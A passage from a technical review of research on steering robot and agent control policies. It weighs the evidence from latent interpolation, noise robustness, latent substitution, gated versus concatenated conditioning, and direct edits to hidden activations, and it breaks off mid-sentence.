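| Zeng and colleagues, 2025 | Linear path between two latents for one kick | Pictures |
| Zeng and colleagues, 2025 | Extrapolation past the usual latent | Tracking errors on three datasets, and pictures of one kick |
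| Zeng and colleagues, 2026 | Random rotation | Success rates and tracking errors on two test sets |

The FB-CPR researchers reported that behaviour varied smoothly along the path and that the robot often did both tasks at once, such as running with its left hand up or moving while spinning. They had chosen vague reward functions that could be combined, the favourable case in the argument above. They did not measure how speed or hand height changed with t.

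They did measure performance in a related experiment, which combined a reward for walking forward at medium speed with each of nine arm-raising rewards. The combined prompts earned 74% as much reward as controllers trained separately for each combination, with a range of 59% to 87%. If they computed the latents with the plain average, each combination's latent lies between those for walking and arm-raising, and the scores are good evidence that such points can be useful. But the experiment tested only one point per pair and gave a single score for both tasks, so it does not show that an operator could gradually trade one behaviour for the other.

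Li and colleagues tested only the midpoint of each path and described the results as meaningful intermediate skills. Their use of a real robot makes this more impressive than a simulation alone, but a midpoint can look intermediate even if there is a sudden jump elsewhere on the path.

Their clearest numerical evidence that adjusting the latent helps comes from using a simulator to search for a better one, leaving the network unchanged. With a 4 kg weight attached to its torso, the robot could not stay balanced on one leg using the original latent, and hit something within five seconds. With the new latent, it balanced for more than 15 seconds. A similar search over a sequence of latents cut the tracking error of a leap by about 29%. As with Capone and colleagues' search for a gating vector, an algorithm found the useful values, so a person did not have to understand the coefficients.

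In Zeng and colleagues' 2025 experiment, both latents came from the same roundhouse kick. Given only targets for its root (its overall position and orientation), the robot turned without lifting its leg. Given only targets for points on its body, it lifted its leg without turning. A latent halfway between the two produced the complete kick. However, each latent already encoded part of the same movement. Averaging the two actions instead of the two latents would have shown whether the latent space contributed anything beyond ordinary averaging.

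Interpolating between the latents for some pairs of commands gave no intuitive intermediate behaviour in PADL (Juravsky, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an older system that turned written commands into latents for a simulated character. A few successful videos therefore can't establish that interpolation works in general. To establish that, researchers would need to choose pairs at random, measure behaviour at several points between each pair, and report the failures.

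### Extrapolation and random noise

Zeng and colleagues also extended the latent beyond its usual value in their 2025 model. Let μ(s, ∅) be the latent the encoder produces when the mask hides every target. Their formula is

z = (1 + λ)μ(s, g) − λμ(s, ∅),

which is the same as

z = μ(s, g) + λ[μ(s, g) − μ(s, ∅)].

The term in brackets isolates what the targets contribute, and a positive λ amplifies it. The robot lost its balance landing a butterfly kick with λ = 0 but stayed up with λ = 0.5. The researchers then measured tracking errors on large sets of motions. The results below are for held-out motions from AMASS, a collection of recorded human movement.

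| λ | Body-point position error (mm) | Joint-angle error (rad) | Velocity error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.1 | 0.223 | 0.305 |
| 0.5 | 59.0 | 0.223 | 0.277 |
| 1 | 58.7 | 0.222 | 0.287 |
| 1.5 | 60.5 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
| 2 | 67.7 | 0.225 | 0.316 |

Zeng and colleagues overstate the benefit when they write that moderate values of λ improve all the tracking results to some extent. On this dataset, position errors fell by about 4% at best, and joint-angle errors hardly changed. On the other two datasets, errors in velocity and turning rate rose at every positive λ. Those two datasets also have identical rows for λ = 2, probably because of a copying mistake.

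The experiment shows that the policy tolerates moderate extrapolation and that its accuracy declines beyond some point. The researchers measured how closely the robot followed the target, not how its behaviour changed with λ, so the experiment does not establish that λ controls the size or speed of a movement.

The 2026 experiment instead added noise by rotating each latent in a random direction. The researchers call the rotation angle the noise level, and it is presumably in degrees. A motion counted as a success if the robot's body stayed close enough to the target positions throughout. One test set, BONES, contains held-out motions from a source used in training, and the other contains motions from different sources.

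| Test set | Noise level | Success rate | Position error (cm) | Error relative to the robot's root (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BONES | 0 | 97.2% | 8.4 | 4.3 |
| | 10 | 97.1% | 8.8 | 4.5 |
| | 20 | 96.5% | 10.7 | 5.1 |
| Other sources | 0 | 98.4% | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| | 10 | 97.8% | 9.7 | 4.5 |
| | 20 | 94.0% | 13.9 | 5.4 |

A 20° rotation moves a latent by about 35% of its length, so this shows considerable robustness, although the failure rate on the second test set rose from 1.6% to 6%. Some of the errors may also have cancelled out across steps if each latent was rotated in its own random direction.

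Robustness to noise can conflict with fine control. If every latent within 20° of the code for walking produced the same walk, a context code would do well on this test, but an operator who slightly changed the latent would see no change in the walk. The experiment tests random directions, which a manipulation test needs as a baseline, but it doesn't test a chosen direction against them.

### Why clusters in a map do not show control

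Several of these studies also map their latent spaces with methods such as t-SNE and UMAP, which reduce hundreds of coefficients to two or three coordinates while keeping neighbouring points together where possible. Latents for walking often form one cluster and latents for jumping another. But the researchers made these maps by encoding prompts and did not run the policy at the points between clusters.

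Clear clusters on a map of the latent space do not show that a policy will move sensibly when given a latent between them. Suppose a designer gives each of five movement types a random vector of 256 numbers, adds a little noise for each clip, and trains a policy on the results. A map would show five clear clusters, but the policy would never have trained on a vector halfway between the codes for walking and jumping, so the designer would have no reason to expect a sensible movement there. Gaps between clusters may mark regions where the policy has had little training. The maps also do not reliably preserve the distances between clusters, and a straight path in the latent space can look bent or broken on them.

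The choice of data can also produce clusters. For the FB-CPR map, the researchers picked one example of each movement type and added clips that resembled it, using a cut-off chosen by eye. This selection favours compact groups. The latents for the reward prompts are more informative. They landed in the matching clusters, which suggests that a reward for running and a recording of running lead to similar latents.

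In addition to their maps, Li and colleagues averaged the latents of each movement type and assigned every clip to the type with the nearest average, which was correct 78.8% of the time. However, they tested the averages on the same clips used to compute them, and many clips were ten-second pieces of the same recording. A stricter test would have computed the averages from some recordings and tested them on others, as a good probing experiment does.

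Zeng and colleagues (2026) call a latent space structured if nearby commands have nearby latents, different behaviours occupy different regions, and moderate noise does little harm. A policy could meet all three conditions without offering predictable control. The first is especially easy to meet because the encoder is a continuous function of the target pose, so a smooth movement traces a smooth path through the latent space even before training.

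### Replacing the whole latent

Substitution tests whether the policy uses the latent at all. The friction mismatch test on the Ant was one example, and Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful one in *NI-ACT*. They used existing recordings of motor cortex activity from monkeys reaching in different directions. A frozen encoder turned one second of activity from each reach into a 128-number latent called the intent, which specified which of three cubes a simulated robot arm should pick up. The policy also received two camera images and the arm's joint positions. It learned from demonstrations, without reinforcement learning, and no monkey controlled the arm.

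The design prevented the policy from guessing the target from the images. Three cubes lay in three of seven possible directions, and the researchers collected a demonstration for each cube in every training layout. The same scene therefore called for three different actions, depending on the intent. The researchers kept the training and test recordings separate.

In 30 new scenes, the arm selected the correct cube every time and completed the grasp in 27. The researchers then substituted a recording from a different direction, keeping the scene and policy the same. The arm never grasped the original cube. In 14 scenes, the new intent pointed at an empty spot. In the other 16, it pointed at another cube, and the arm went for that cube in 13 and lifted nothing in three.

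The 13 redirected attempts matter because an unfamiliar or damaged latent would more likely make the arm fail than send it to the one cube that matched. Even the matching intents came from arbitrary recordings with the right direction, so changing the recording did no harm as long as the direction stayed the same. Substitution had a similar effect with a second monkey, reducing correct selections from at least 29 of 30 scenes to 2.

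This is strong evidence that the latent determines the target, but not that its 128 numbers have separate meanings. Scrambling the numbers and unscrambling them inside the policy would again leave every result unchanged. Two simpler inputs, a two-number direction and a one-hot label with an entry for each of the seven directions, also passed the test. With each of the three inputs, the arm selected the original cube in only one to three of 30 scenes after substitution. The test therefore could not distinguish a latent with rich internal structure from a simple label. Replacing only some of the numbers, as Schrum and colleagues did with slices of their skill latent, would have tested the parts of the latent separately.

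Grasp success varied more across the inputs. Over 132 scenes, the arm completed the grasp in 81% with the full latent, 69% with the label, and 65% with the two-number direction. Li and colleagues then ran two controls on 102 of those scenes.

| Input to the policy | Coefficients | Completed grasps |
|---|---|---|
| Latent from one recording | 128 | 78.4% |
| Average latent for the decoded direction | 128 | 81.4% |
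| One-hot label, joined to the arm's state | 7 | 68.6% |
| One-hot label, as a separate input token | 7 | 53.9% |

The second row is the most relevant to whether the latent is a control interface. Replacing each latent with one of seven fixed vectors did not make the grasps worse, so differences between recordings of the same direction did not contribute to them. For this task, the latent worked much like a context code for seven cases.

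The researchers suggest that the arrangement of the seven vectors helped the policy learn, but the vectors' size may also explain the result, since they have many more numbers than the label. Separating the two explanations would require random codes of the same size, as the researchers acknowledge. In the last two rows, changing only where the label enters the network changed the success rate by almost 15 percentage points. The researchers did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

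A comparison between two brain areas shows again that decoding a goal correctly doesn't guarantee good control. In 114 scenes, decoders for both areas identified the right target. In those scenes, the arm completed 91 grasps using latents from the premotor cortex and 63 using latents from the primary motor cortex. The researchers think the primary motor cortex latents contain more detail about the monkey's movement, which doesn't help the robot.

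They did not try interpolating between the latents for two directions. The demonstrations covered only seven directions, so the arm might have reached for a point in between, chosen one of the two, or failed to reach either.

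## Controlled comparisons with a plain network input

Li, Lee and colleagues found that changing only where a label entered the network affected how often their robot arm succeeded. The effect of such a detail can easily be mistaken for evidence about the latent itself. To show that gating gives an operator something that a plain input lacks, researchers would have to train both designs on the same signal and then vary that signal across its range in each. Several groups have trained both designs, but they nearly always compared rewards rather than how the signal changed the policy's behavior.

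### What has to be the same

Both policies in the comparison need to receive the same information. A policy that is given the floor's friction has an advantage over one that must estimate it, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of how the signal enters the network. The signal's format also matters, because a one-hot label and a continuous number can encode the same fact, yet one may be easier to learn from.

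Network size is harder to equalise, because an ordinary network can match either the whole hypernetwork design or only the smaller network whose weights the hypernetwork generates. A careful study includes both baselines. The Ant friction experiment had no ordinary network as small as the gated policy, so the cause of the difference in falls remained unclear.

The training algorithm, reward, training contexts, number of steps and tuning effort should match. Results should come from several random seeds, with none discarded. The evaluation also has to measure the property in dispute. If the claim is that an operator can turn the robot by ten degrees, average reward is the wrong measurement.

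### Reversed motors and swapped controls

Benad and colleagues followed their theory of sign flips with experiments on 14 simulated tasks, the Actuator Inversion Benchmark. In five tasks, a hidden switch may reverse every motor. In three, it may swap two control channels. In another, defined by an ordinary differential equation (ODE), the sign of a continuous coefficient determines which way the agent should push. The remaining five vary only quantities such as gravity, friction or motor strength, where a single compromise behaviour often works.

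The researchers trained each agent on 20 contexts, then tested it on those 20, on 20 new contexts from the same range, and on 20 with physical quantities outside that range. All four designs below used the same learning algorithm, with ten seeds each. Scores run from about 0 to 1 and are interquartile means, which exclude the top and bottom quarters of the results.

Two of the designs receive the true context. The other two infer an eight-number latent from the robot's recent movements, using an encoder trained to help predict how the state will change. The paper's proposed design, DMA\*-SH, passes this latent to a hypernetwork, which generates the weights of a small module that the policy, the critic and the prediction network all use.

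| Source of the context | Joined to the state | Through a hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Given | 0.73 (0.71–0.75) | 0.76 (0.75–0.77) |
| Inferred | 0.75 (0.73–0.76) | 0.79 (0.78–0.79) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. With either source of context, the hypernetwork has a small but fairly consistent advantage. The paper's reported gain of 11.5% over concatenation is larger because it compares a hypernetwork using inferred context with a plain network given the context as input, on contexts outside the training range. When both designs use an inferred latent, the hypernetwork scores 0.68 on those contexts and the plain network scores 0.64, a gain of about 6%.

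Whether the policy received context mattered much more than how the context entered the network. On the nine tasks with incompatible contexts, a policy without context scored 0.41, concatenation of the true context scored 0.74, and the shared hypernetwork scored 0.80. Concatenation's good score fits the earlier worked example, in which a small ReLU network handled a two-valued sign flip exactly. The hypernetwork also outscored the concatenated latent on the training contexts, 0.84 to 0.80, so it seems to help the agent learn the task more than it helps with unfamiliar contexts in particular.

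Results for individual tasks outside the training range are less uniform.

| Design | Point mass (max. 100) | ODE (max. 200) | Running cheetah (max. 1,000) | Ball in cup (max. 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given context, concatenated | 65 | 126 | 279 | 821 |
| Given context, hypernetwork | 70 | 172 | 241 | 691 |
| Inferred latent, concatenated | 70 | 168 | 225 | 749 |
| Inferred latent, shared hypernetwork | 71 | 173 | 252 | 719 |

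Concatenating the true context was clearly the best of these designs for catching a ball in a cup. It was also slightly ahead for the cheetah, a two-legged runner whose motors may be reversed, but its confidence interval there overlaps the shared hypernetwork's.

Concatenation did badly on the ODE task only when the policy received the raw coefficients, which were up to twice as large as any in training. Concatenating the inferred latent, whose entries a softmax keeps between 0 and 1, worked almost as well as the hypernetwork. The problem may therefore have been input values beyond the training range more than concatenation itself. On the point mass, normalisation and random masking of the encoder's inputs also mattered more than the hypernetwork. An earlier encoder without either scored 42 with concatenation. Adding both raised the score to 70, and the shared hypernetwork then added one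 more point.

Even the comparison between the two inferred latents changes several things at once. One encoder masked 20% of its inputs and the other 40%, because each design worked best at its own setting. The hypernetwork also adds weights. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, its last layer would need about a million weights to generate the module in one step, or fewer to generate it in pieces. An ordinary policy for the cheetah has roughly 70,000 weights in total.

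Sharing the hypernetwork also contributed to the result, so multiplication alone does not explain it. Performance fell when the policy, critic and prediction network each had its own hypernetwork. When Benad and colleagues let the policy's training signal alter the shared hypernetwork, returns dropped to nearly zero on the incompatible-context tasks they tested.

### Why the best design's latent held less information

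Benad and colleagues estimated the mutual information between latent and context. The latent that drove the shared hypernetwork had less mutual information with the context than the concatenated latents did, but it produced higher returns. The best design therefore did not have the most informative latent, which suggests that a readable latent was not what made its policy good.

Their explanation separates a context into a mode, such as normal or reversed motors, and a continuous quantity, such as mass. Mistaking the mode sends the robot the wrong way, but a mistake about mass may matter very little because the same behaviour works for many masses. A latent can lose detail about mass without hurting the policy, as long as it still identifies the mode. Less variation in the latent also lowers an upper bound on the noise in the policy's training updates. This shows how discarding detail could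 help learning, although lowering the bound doesn't guarantee less noise.

The measurements broadly support this account. In the point-mass task, returns peaked just as the latent finished gaining information about the mode, and they did not improve as it later gained information about mass. In a task where a two-link arm reaches for a target, returns kept rising as the latent continued to gain information about arm length, which is useful because it affects how far each joint has to turn. The researchers say they arrived at this interpretation after seeing the results.

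The point-mass latents have a similar geometry. For different masses in the same mode, the average concatenated latents had cosine similarities from 0.53 to 1, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. With the shared hypernetwork, these similarities were all close to 1. Between modes, the similarity was 0.01–0.03 for the concatenated latent and 0.14–0.23 for the hypernetwork's. The better-performing hypernetwork therefore mainly removed differences within each mode and did not separate the modes more sharply.

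A latent that identifies the mode but represents everything else imprecisely is close to a context code. An engineer could probably read from it whether the motors are reversed, but would get a poorer estimate of the mass. In this experiment, multiplicative conditioning came with higher returns and a less informative latent. Nobody set the latent by hand, so it is unknown whether it would work as a control.

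### Earlier comparisons

*Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Decision Adapter, the design that receives the true context through a hypernetwork. The comparison is unusually well controlled because the researchers used the same algorithm for every design, adjusted layer widths to keep the number of weights about equal, and ran 16 seeds. The Decision Adapter did best on an ODE task, especially outside the training range. When the researchers varied only the pole length in a pole-balancing task, it tied with concatenation, and both came close to the maximum reward.

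The Decision Adapter and the concatenation policy no longer performed equally when the researchers added irrelevant numbers to the context, which were always 1 in training and 0 in testing. The Decision Adapter still balanced the pole well with 100 of these numbers, while the concatenation policy did significantly worse with only 20. The researchers found the same pattern when an Ant had to walk with different body masses.

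This is a partial test of selectivity, since changing an irrelevant number should not change behaviour. It is a harsh test for a plain input because a number that is always 1 during training acts as a bias. The network therefore isn't trained to ignore it, and setting 20 such numbers to 0 shifts all the first-layer units at once. The Decision Adapter's hypernetwork receives the same misleading numbers, but the state can also bypass the generated module, which may limit the damage. The test doesn't show whether the relevant number (the pole's length or the Ant's mass) works as a graded control.

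*Recomposing the Reinforcement Learning Building Blocks with Hypernetworks* (Sarafian, Keynan and Kraus, 2021) first tested hypernetworks in the critic, where the state generates the weights of a network that evaluates actions. To control for size, it compared this critic with two ordinary networks, one as small as the generated network and one with as many weights as the whole hypernetwork, about nine million. The hypernetwork usually scored higher. The exceptions were on the Ant task, where the large ordinary network or a specialised dense design did better. When the action generated the weights instead, results were generally worse than from concatenating the state and action.

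They then gave policies a known context, either a direction of travel or a target speed. With MAML, a method that trains a policy to adapt quickly to new tasks, the hypernetwork policy scored roughly 50% higher than the concatenation policy, averaged over five seeds. Performance also varied less with the hypernetwork across 50 separate training updates at each of four stages of learning, so each update was more reliable. That is a good reason to expect faster learning, but it does not show whether a person could use the context as a control.

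Another of their experiments comes closer to testing a control beyond its training range. Simulated cheetahs trained on target speeds from 0 to 2.5 and then had to run at 2.5 to 3. The hypernetwork agent earned slightly less reward than the concatenation agent on the training speeds but more on the new ones. But both agents inferred the target speed from experience, so the experiment did not test what happens when an operator turns up a speed setting.

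Bauersfeld and colleagues trained racing drones to respect a thrust limit set by an operator, and compared their lap times with those of specialists, each trained for one limit. On average over the tested settings, the plain-input policy was 2.63% slower than the specialists, a policy using FiLM alone was 2.80% slower, and a policy that received the limit both through FiLM and as a direct input was 0.54% slower. FiLM alone therefore did not improve lap times over the plain input, but both FiLM policies completed the course at the lowest limit, where the plain-input policy crashed.

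The 0.54% figure is also less reliable than it looks because the researchers reported the best of three seeds for each design. When they later averaged over three seeds to choose a network size, the combined design was 2.09% slower than the specialists at the selected size, which is not far from the plain input's best result. On a real drone, the combined design again did better, at 1.91% against 4.52% for the plain input.

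### Not all multiplicative designs are equal

Akman and Kucharski (2026), in *PC3D*, trained teams of agents to cooperate when the number of teammates varies between episodes. Each agent estimates a context from its own observations, and the context then modifies its policy. A hypernetwork often did slightly worse than FiLM. If multiplication were decisive, the hypernetwork should have done at least as well, because it can vary its multipliers most freely.

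| Task and team sizes | FiLM | Hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Covering landmarks, training sizes | −39.90 ± 0.72 | −39.62 ± 1.00 |
| Covering landmarks, validation sizes | −48.09 ± 1.03 | −48.41 ± 1.40 |
| Covering landmarks, larger test sizes | −79.18 ± 1.52 | −80.58 ± 1.95 |
| Collecting food, training sizes | 7.91 ± 0.70 | 6.73 ± 1.02 |
| Collecting food, validation sizes | 4.47 ± 0.30 | 3.97 ± 0.61 |
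| Collecting food, larger test sizes | 8.98 ± 0.08 | 8.54 ± 0.63 |

Higher is better, and the margins are standard deviations over five seeds. FiLM scored higher in five of the six rows, but the difference is noticeable only for collecting food. Akman and Kucharski suggest that the hypernetwork's extra flexibility encouraged adjustments that suited particular team sizes and transferred poorly. The two designs also differ in where they act, since FiLM changed the features entering the output layer, while the hypernetwork changed that layer's weights. The researchers chose FiLM over concatenation so that the context would not compete with the other features, but this experiment did not include a concatenation policy to test that reasoning.

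A study of novelty detection also favours FiLM, for a reason somewhat relevant to graded control. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, trained a network on recorded behaviour to predict the output of a fixed random network, so that the prediction error was large for unfamiliar actions. A policy then had to find actions with a small error by following the error's gradient. It could not get the error down to the level of the recorded actions when the random network received the state and action as one joined vector, but it could when the state acted through FiLM, and it then learned to imitate the recorded behaviour.

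Following a gradient is a little like adjusting a dial, because the effect of a small step has to continue in roughly the same direction over the next few steps. The result therefore suggests that a network with FiLM can respond more smoothly to its inputs. But of the designs considered, which included gating and bilinear layers, only FiLM worked for the random network, so the benefit did not come from multiplication in general. The policy was also adjusting the action, which was the main input, while the state supplied the gains. In a walking policy, the latent would supply the gains, so a smooth response to the main input does not establish that a sweep of the latent would be smooth.

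### Higher return is not better control

Most of these experiments changed the environment and the context together. When the Ant became heavier, the policy also received a larger mass value, so a good return shows that the policy performed well when both changed. A manipulation test would change the mass value and keep the Ant's actual mass fixed.

| Study | What changed at test time | What the researchers compared |
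|---|---|---|
| Benad and colleagues | The physics, and with it the context | Return |
| Beukman and colleagues | The physics and context together, and irrelevant context entries | Return |
| Sarafian and colleagues | The task, and with it the context | Return, learning speed and variation between updates |
| Bauersfeld and colleagues | The operator's thrust limit | Lap times and crashes |
| Akman and Kucharski | The number of agents | Return |

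The less adjustable policy can even earn a higher return. Suppose two Ants walk equally well on every floor, but one lengthens its stride steadily as the friction input rises, while the other switches between two gaits. They earn the same return, although only the first offers graded control. If the switching Ant is also less sensitive to errors in the friction estimate, it may earn more.

Of these studies, only the drone experiment changed an operator's command while keeping the physics the same. Its plain-input policy had lap times close to the specialists' at nearly every setting, with a largest gap of 3.52%, so the plain input worked as a thrust control over most of its range. This is unsurprising, because the reward penalised the drone for exceeding the limit, but it means that an operator can have a useful control without gating.

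### Plain inputs that people can steer

Some of the best evidence for steerable latents comes from policies that take the latent as a plain input. Wu and colleagues' humanoid controller, which raised its right arm almost in proportion to a change in the skill, receives the skill by concatenation. The published code for the skill-discovery methods DIAYN and METRA also joins the skill to the observation before the first layer. These policies did not need a gate for any control their skills provide.

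Adding and subtracting plain inputs can work too. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, published in 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained one recurrent network on 20 simple tasks. A separate input unit told the network which task to perform. In the task called Go, it had to respond towards a stimulus, and in Anti, away from it. Delayed versions of both required it to wait first. The researchers then left the unit for delayed Anti off and set the inputs to

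Anti + delayed Go − Go.

The network performed delayed Anti well. Subtracting Go from delayed Go apparently isolated an instruction to wait, which the network could apply to Anti. Other combinations of inputs did not work, so the network's success was not just due to a general tolerance of unusual inputs.

Concatenation partly explains this result. Each task unit adds a fixed vector to the input of the recurrent layer, so the combination adds exactly the sum of the three vectors. The network learned through training to turn that sum into the matching behaviour over many nonlinear steps. It had also been trained on delayed Anti with that task's own unit, so the combination was a new input that produced a behaviour it had already learned. The study used supervised learning, and its inputs selected whole tasks, so it shows that plain inputs can be combined but provides little evidence about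 small adjustments.

### The missing test for the walking robot

Capone and colleagues' experiments do not compare a gated policy with a concatenation policy trained on the same unit vector c = (cos θ, sin θ). In such a comparison, both policies should have the same reward, algorithm, training directions and number of steps, with perhaps ten seeds each. One concatenation network should match the gated policy's total number of weights, and a second should have the more usual size. Adding a gated policy with an ordinary critic would show whether any difference comes from the policy or from the critic's unusual form.

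Changing θ sweeps the heading in either design. For speed, an operator could scale the direction vector by α or multiply the output by α before tanh. In the gated policy, these are the same operation, because its output before tanh is linear in c and has no bias. In a concatenation policy, they differ. As long as the same ReLU units stay on, the two outputs are

- scaled direction vector: Ps + αQc + r;
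- output gain: αPs + αQc + αr.

Scaling the direction vector leaves P, the response to the robot's state, at full strength. The output gain and gate scaling both weaken everything, including the corrections that keep the robot balanced. At α = 0.5, a robot with a scaled direction input might therefore recover better from a push than one with a scaled output or gate. It might also fail to slow down, or turn off course, because it has never received a vector of that length. Algebra alone isn't enough to predict the result, because scaling the vector may switch some units on or off.

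The sweep should cover α from 0 to about 2 and headings in steps of 5°, much finer than the 45° between training directions. Runs should start at rest, in mid-stride and just after a push. The researchers would record heading, speed, torso height, energy use and falls for every setting. They should also change θ and α together to see whether their effects stay separate. Running every test with and without a torque penalty would show whether speed fails to increase at α = 2 because of the gate or because the reward pushes the motors to their limits.

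This would compare whole vectors. Testing single coefficients takes one more step, which applies only to the gated policy. The researchers would sweep each learned coefficient, put the coefficients on a common scale, and then repeat the sweep along many randomly rotated sets of axes. The random axes would show how selective a coefficient could look by chance.

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
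| The concatenation policy steers as accurately as the gated one and slows as smoothly when the direction vector shrinks | A control interface in both designs, with no special role for gating |
| Shrinking its direction vector fails, but an output gain works as well as scaling the gate | A usable speed control that any policy can have by multiplying its output |
| The concatenation policy loses its heading or falls under both methods, while the gated policy keeps walking | Capone and colleagues' claim that gating adds control |
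| Headings jump towards the trained directions, or small changes in α have no effect until the gait suddenly changes | A context code, in whichever design shows it |
| The learned coefficients are more selective than the random axes, in most seeds | An interface whose individual coefficients have meanings |
| The learned coefficients are no more selective than the random axes | At most an interface through the whole vector |

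A policy trained on different commanded speeds would be a useful reference because it would show how well the Ant can control its speed when it is rewarded for doing so. If this policy slows down much more cleanly than the others, then the speed control that appeared without training for it is a rough substitute for trained speed control.

A small version of the test might not need any new training. Capone and colleagues have trained ordinary networks for the Go1 that receive cos θ and sin θ as inputs. If they kept the weights, they could sweep the direction input and the output gain on both those networks and the gated ones. The headings would have to stay within 45° of straight ahead because there were only three training directions.

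## Interventions on policies built without a separate latent

So far, operators have steered policies by changing an input, either a command or a latent. Researchers can also freeze a policy and change its activations, the outputs of its hidden units. If this steers the robot predictably, the policy contains controls that nobody designed. The stock Ant is a useful test because it learns only to run along a fixed axis and receives no command.

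### Driving single units in a robot's policy

Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, found a unit that moves an Ant sideways, although the Ant had only learned to run forward. When they replaced the unit's output with a positive number, the Ant moved left, and a negative number made it move right. Their method imitates experiments in which neuroscientists stimulated parts of a monkey's motor cortex and mapped the movements that followed. It has five steps:

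1. Run the trained policy for five episodes, recording the output of every hidden unit and every movement attribute of interest, such as speed or turning rate.
2. Turn each recording into a spectrogram, which shows how strongly it oscillates at each frequency in successive windows of 64 time steps.
3. For each attribute, choose the unit with the most similar spectrogram, measured by the sum of squared differences.
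4. Compare the timing of the two oscillations at their main frequency. If the average phase difference is p, the sign and strength of the match are ρ = 1 − 2|p|/π, which is 1 when they rise together and −1 when one rises as the other falls.
5. Overwrite the unit's output with c·ρ, choosing c by trial or letting a feedback controller adjust it.

The third step always returns a unit, even if no unit controls the attribute. Frequency is also a loose criterion for a walking robot, because much of its body moves at the rhythm of its stride. Only overwriting the unit shows whether it controls the attribute.

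The change-of-basis argument against single coefficients in a bilinear policy does not apply to these units. Each unit has its own nonlinearity, so mixing several units would generally change what the policy does. Single units can therefore have stable meanings, but this is not guaranteed.

The main numerical test put a simulated car that had learned to drive in light traffic on 20 unfamiliar maps with about three times as many vehicles, plus cones and broken-down cars. Five licensed drivers supervised it. In one version they could take over the steering and throttle, and in another they pressed keys that activated units matched to speed and side distance.

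| Who controlled the car | Success rate | Collisions per episode | Steps with human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy alone | 0.75 | 3.37 | 0 |
| The policy, with a person taking over the steering and throttle | 0.92 | 0.32 | 31 |
| The policy, with a person activating units | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3 |
| A person alone | 0.95 | 0.47 | 406 |

The first row is a weak baseline because the supervisors added human judgement as well as a new control. The two middle rows are a fairer comparison, and in them the units worked at least as well as the steering and throttle. The drop from 31 steps to 3 is partly due to the counting method, since a key press could keep a unit active for many steps.

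Li, Peng and colleagues also tested a four-legged robot that had learned to walk on rough ground but could not sense obstacles. On a course full of obstacles, it travelled an average of 6.6 (presumably metres) on its own and 16.9 when a person steered it using the policy's turning and speed units. A policy trained on that course with a camera reached 18.6.

More complicated movements took several units. To make a two-legged robot do a backflip, the researchers activated units matched to height, pitch and knee force. The two knees could respond unequally and make the robot roll, an off-target effect that the operator has to notice and can correct by activating another unit. The researchers demonstrated the backflip but gave no measurements of how often it worked.

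### Changing where a maze-solving network goes

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to change where an agent was going. The agent sees only a picture of a maze and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the cheese is somewhere else, the agent sometimes heads for it and sometimes heads for the corner instead.

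A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. The researchers looked at pictures of these grids and found 11 channels with high activations near the cheese. They then replaced the activations in those channels with ones from another maze. At squares where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge, the network's preferred action changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when it had the cheese in the same place.

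A second measurement gives weaker support. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, substitution changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese position was random and by 0.88% when it was the same, so most of the change was unrelated to the cheese's position. But many of those squares have only one sensible way to go, so the test at diverging routes is more relevant to steering.

The researchers then edited the activations by hand. They set one activation, out of 32,768 at that layer, to +5.5 at the grid position corresponding to a chosen square. The network often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese, targeted every square in turn, and computed

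(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n),

where each p is the probability of taking the correct next step on the direct path. On 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

These scores are per step, not rates of reaching the target. At 0.647 per step, the probability of taking ten correct steps in a row is about 1.3%. The agent can turn back after a mistake, so it will reach the target more often than that, but the control is clearly partial. Control was weakest for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the 11 channels can't be the only way the cheese affects the network.

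Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a vector for the top-right corner attracted the network to that corner, but subtracting it did not repel the network. Adjusting the strength of either vector made little difference, so each works more like a switch than a graded control.

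### Learning the controls with a second network

In both studies, the researchers decided what to look for. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) instead trained a second network to discover the controls.

The base model learned by imitation, predicting each next action in recordings of agents that visited coloured squares in a set order. The recordings did not include rewards or labels for the colour an agent was heading for. One version used a 7 × 7 grid. In another, the model controlled the Ant by setting all eight joint torques.

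The first experiment tested whether the model's activations contained the current subgoal, such as reaching blue. In the grid version, a linear probe's accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle. Guessing among the four subgoals would be right about 25% of the time. Perfect accuracy was impossible because the first few steps towards red may also lead towards green.

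They then steered the model by changing its activations e at one layer:

e ← e + Ue.

Here U is a matrix, so the edit multiplies the activations rather than adding a fixed vector to them. The researchers used the subgoal labels to train one matrix per subgoal. Activating the matrices in the right order let the model complete sequences that were longer than any in its training data and in new orders, with a high success rate. A probe could decode the subgoal in layers from the middle to the last, but the matrices worked best near the middle, so a layer where a goal is easy to decode is not necessarily a good place to change it.

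The next step was to do without labels. The second network, called a metacontroller, has three main parts:

- **An encoder** proposes a latent code of eight numbers at every step. During training, it receives the activations for the whole recording, including the future, because an agent's destination may only become clear later.
- **A switch** outputs a number β between 0 and 1, using only the present and past. The code in use is z_t = β_t · (new proposal) + (1 − β_t) · z_{t−1}, so the old code stays in place while β is 0.
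- **A decoder**, which is a hypernetwork, turns the code into a matrix U that edits the frozen base model.

Training minimises the sum over time steps of

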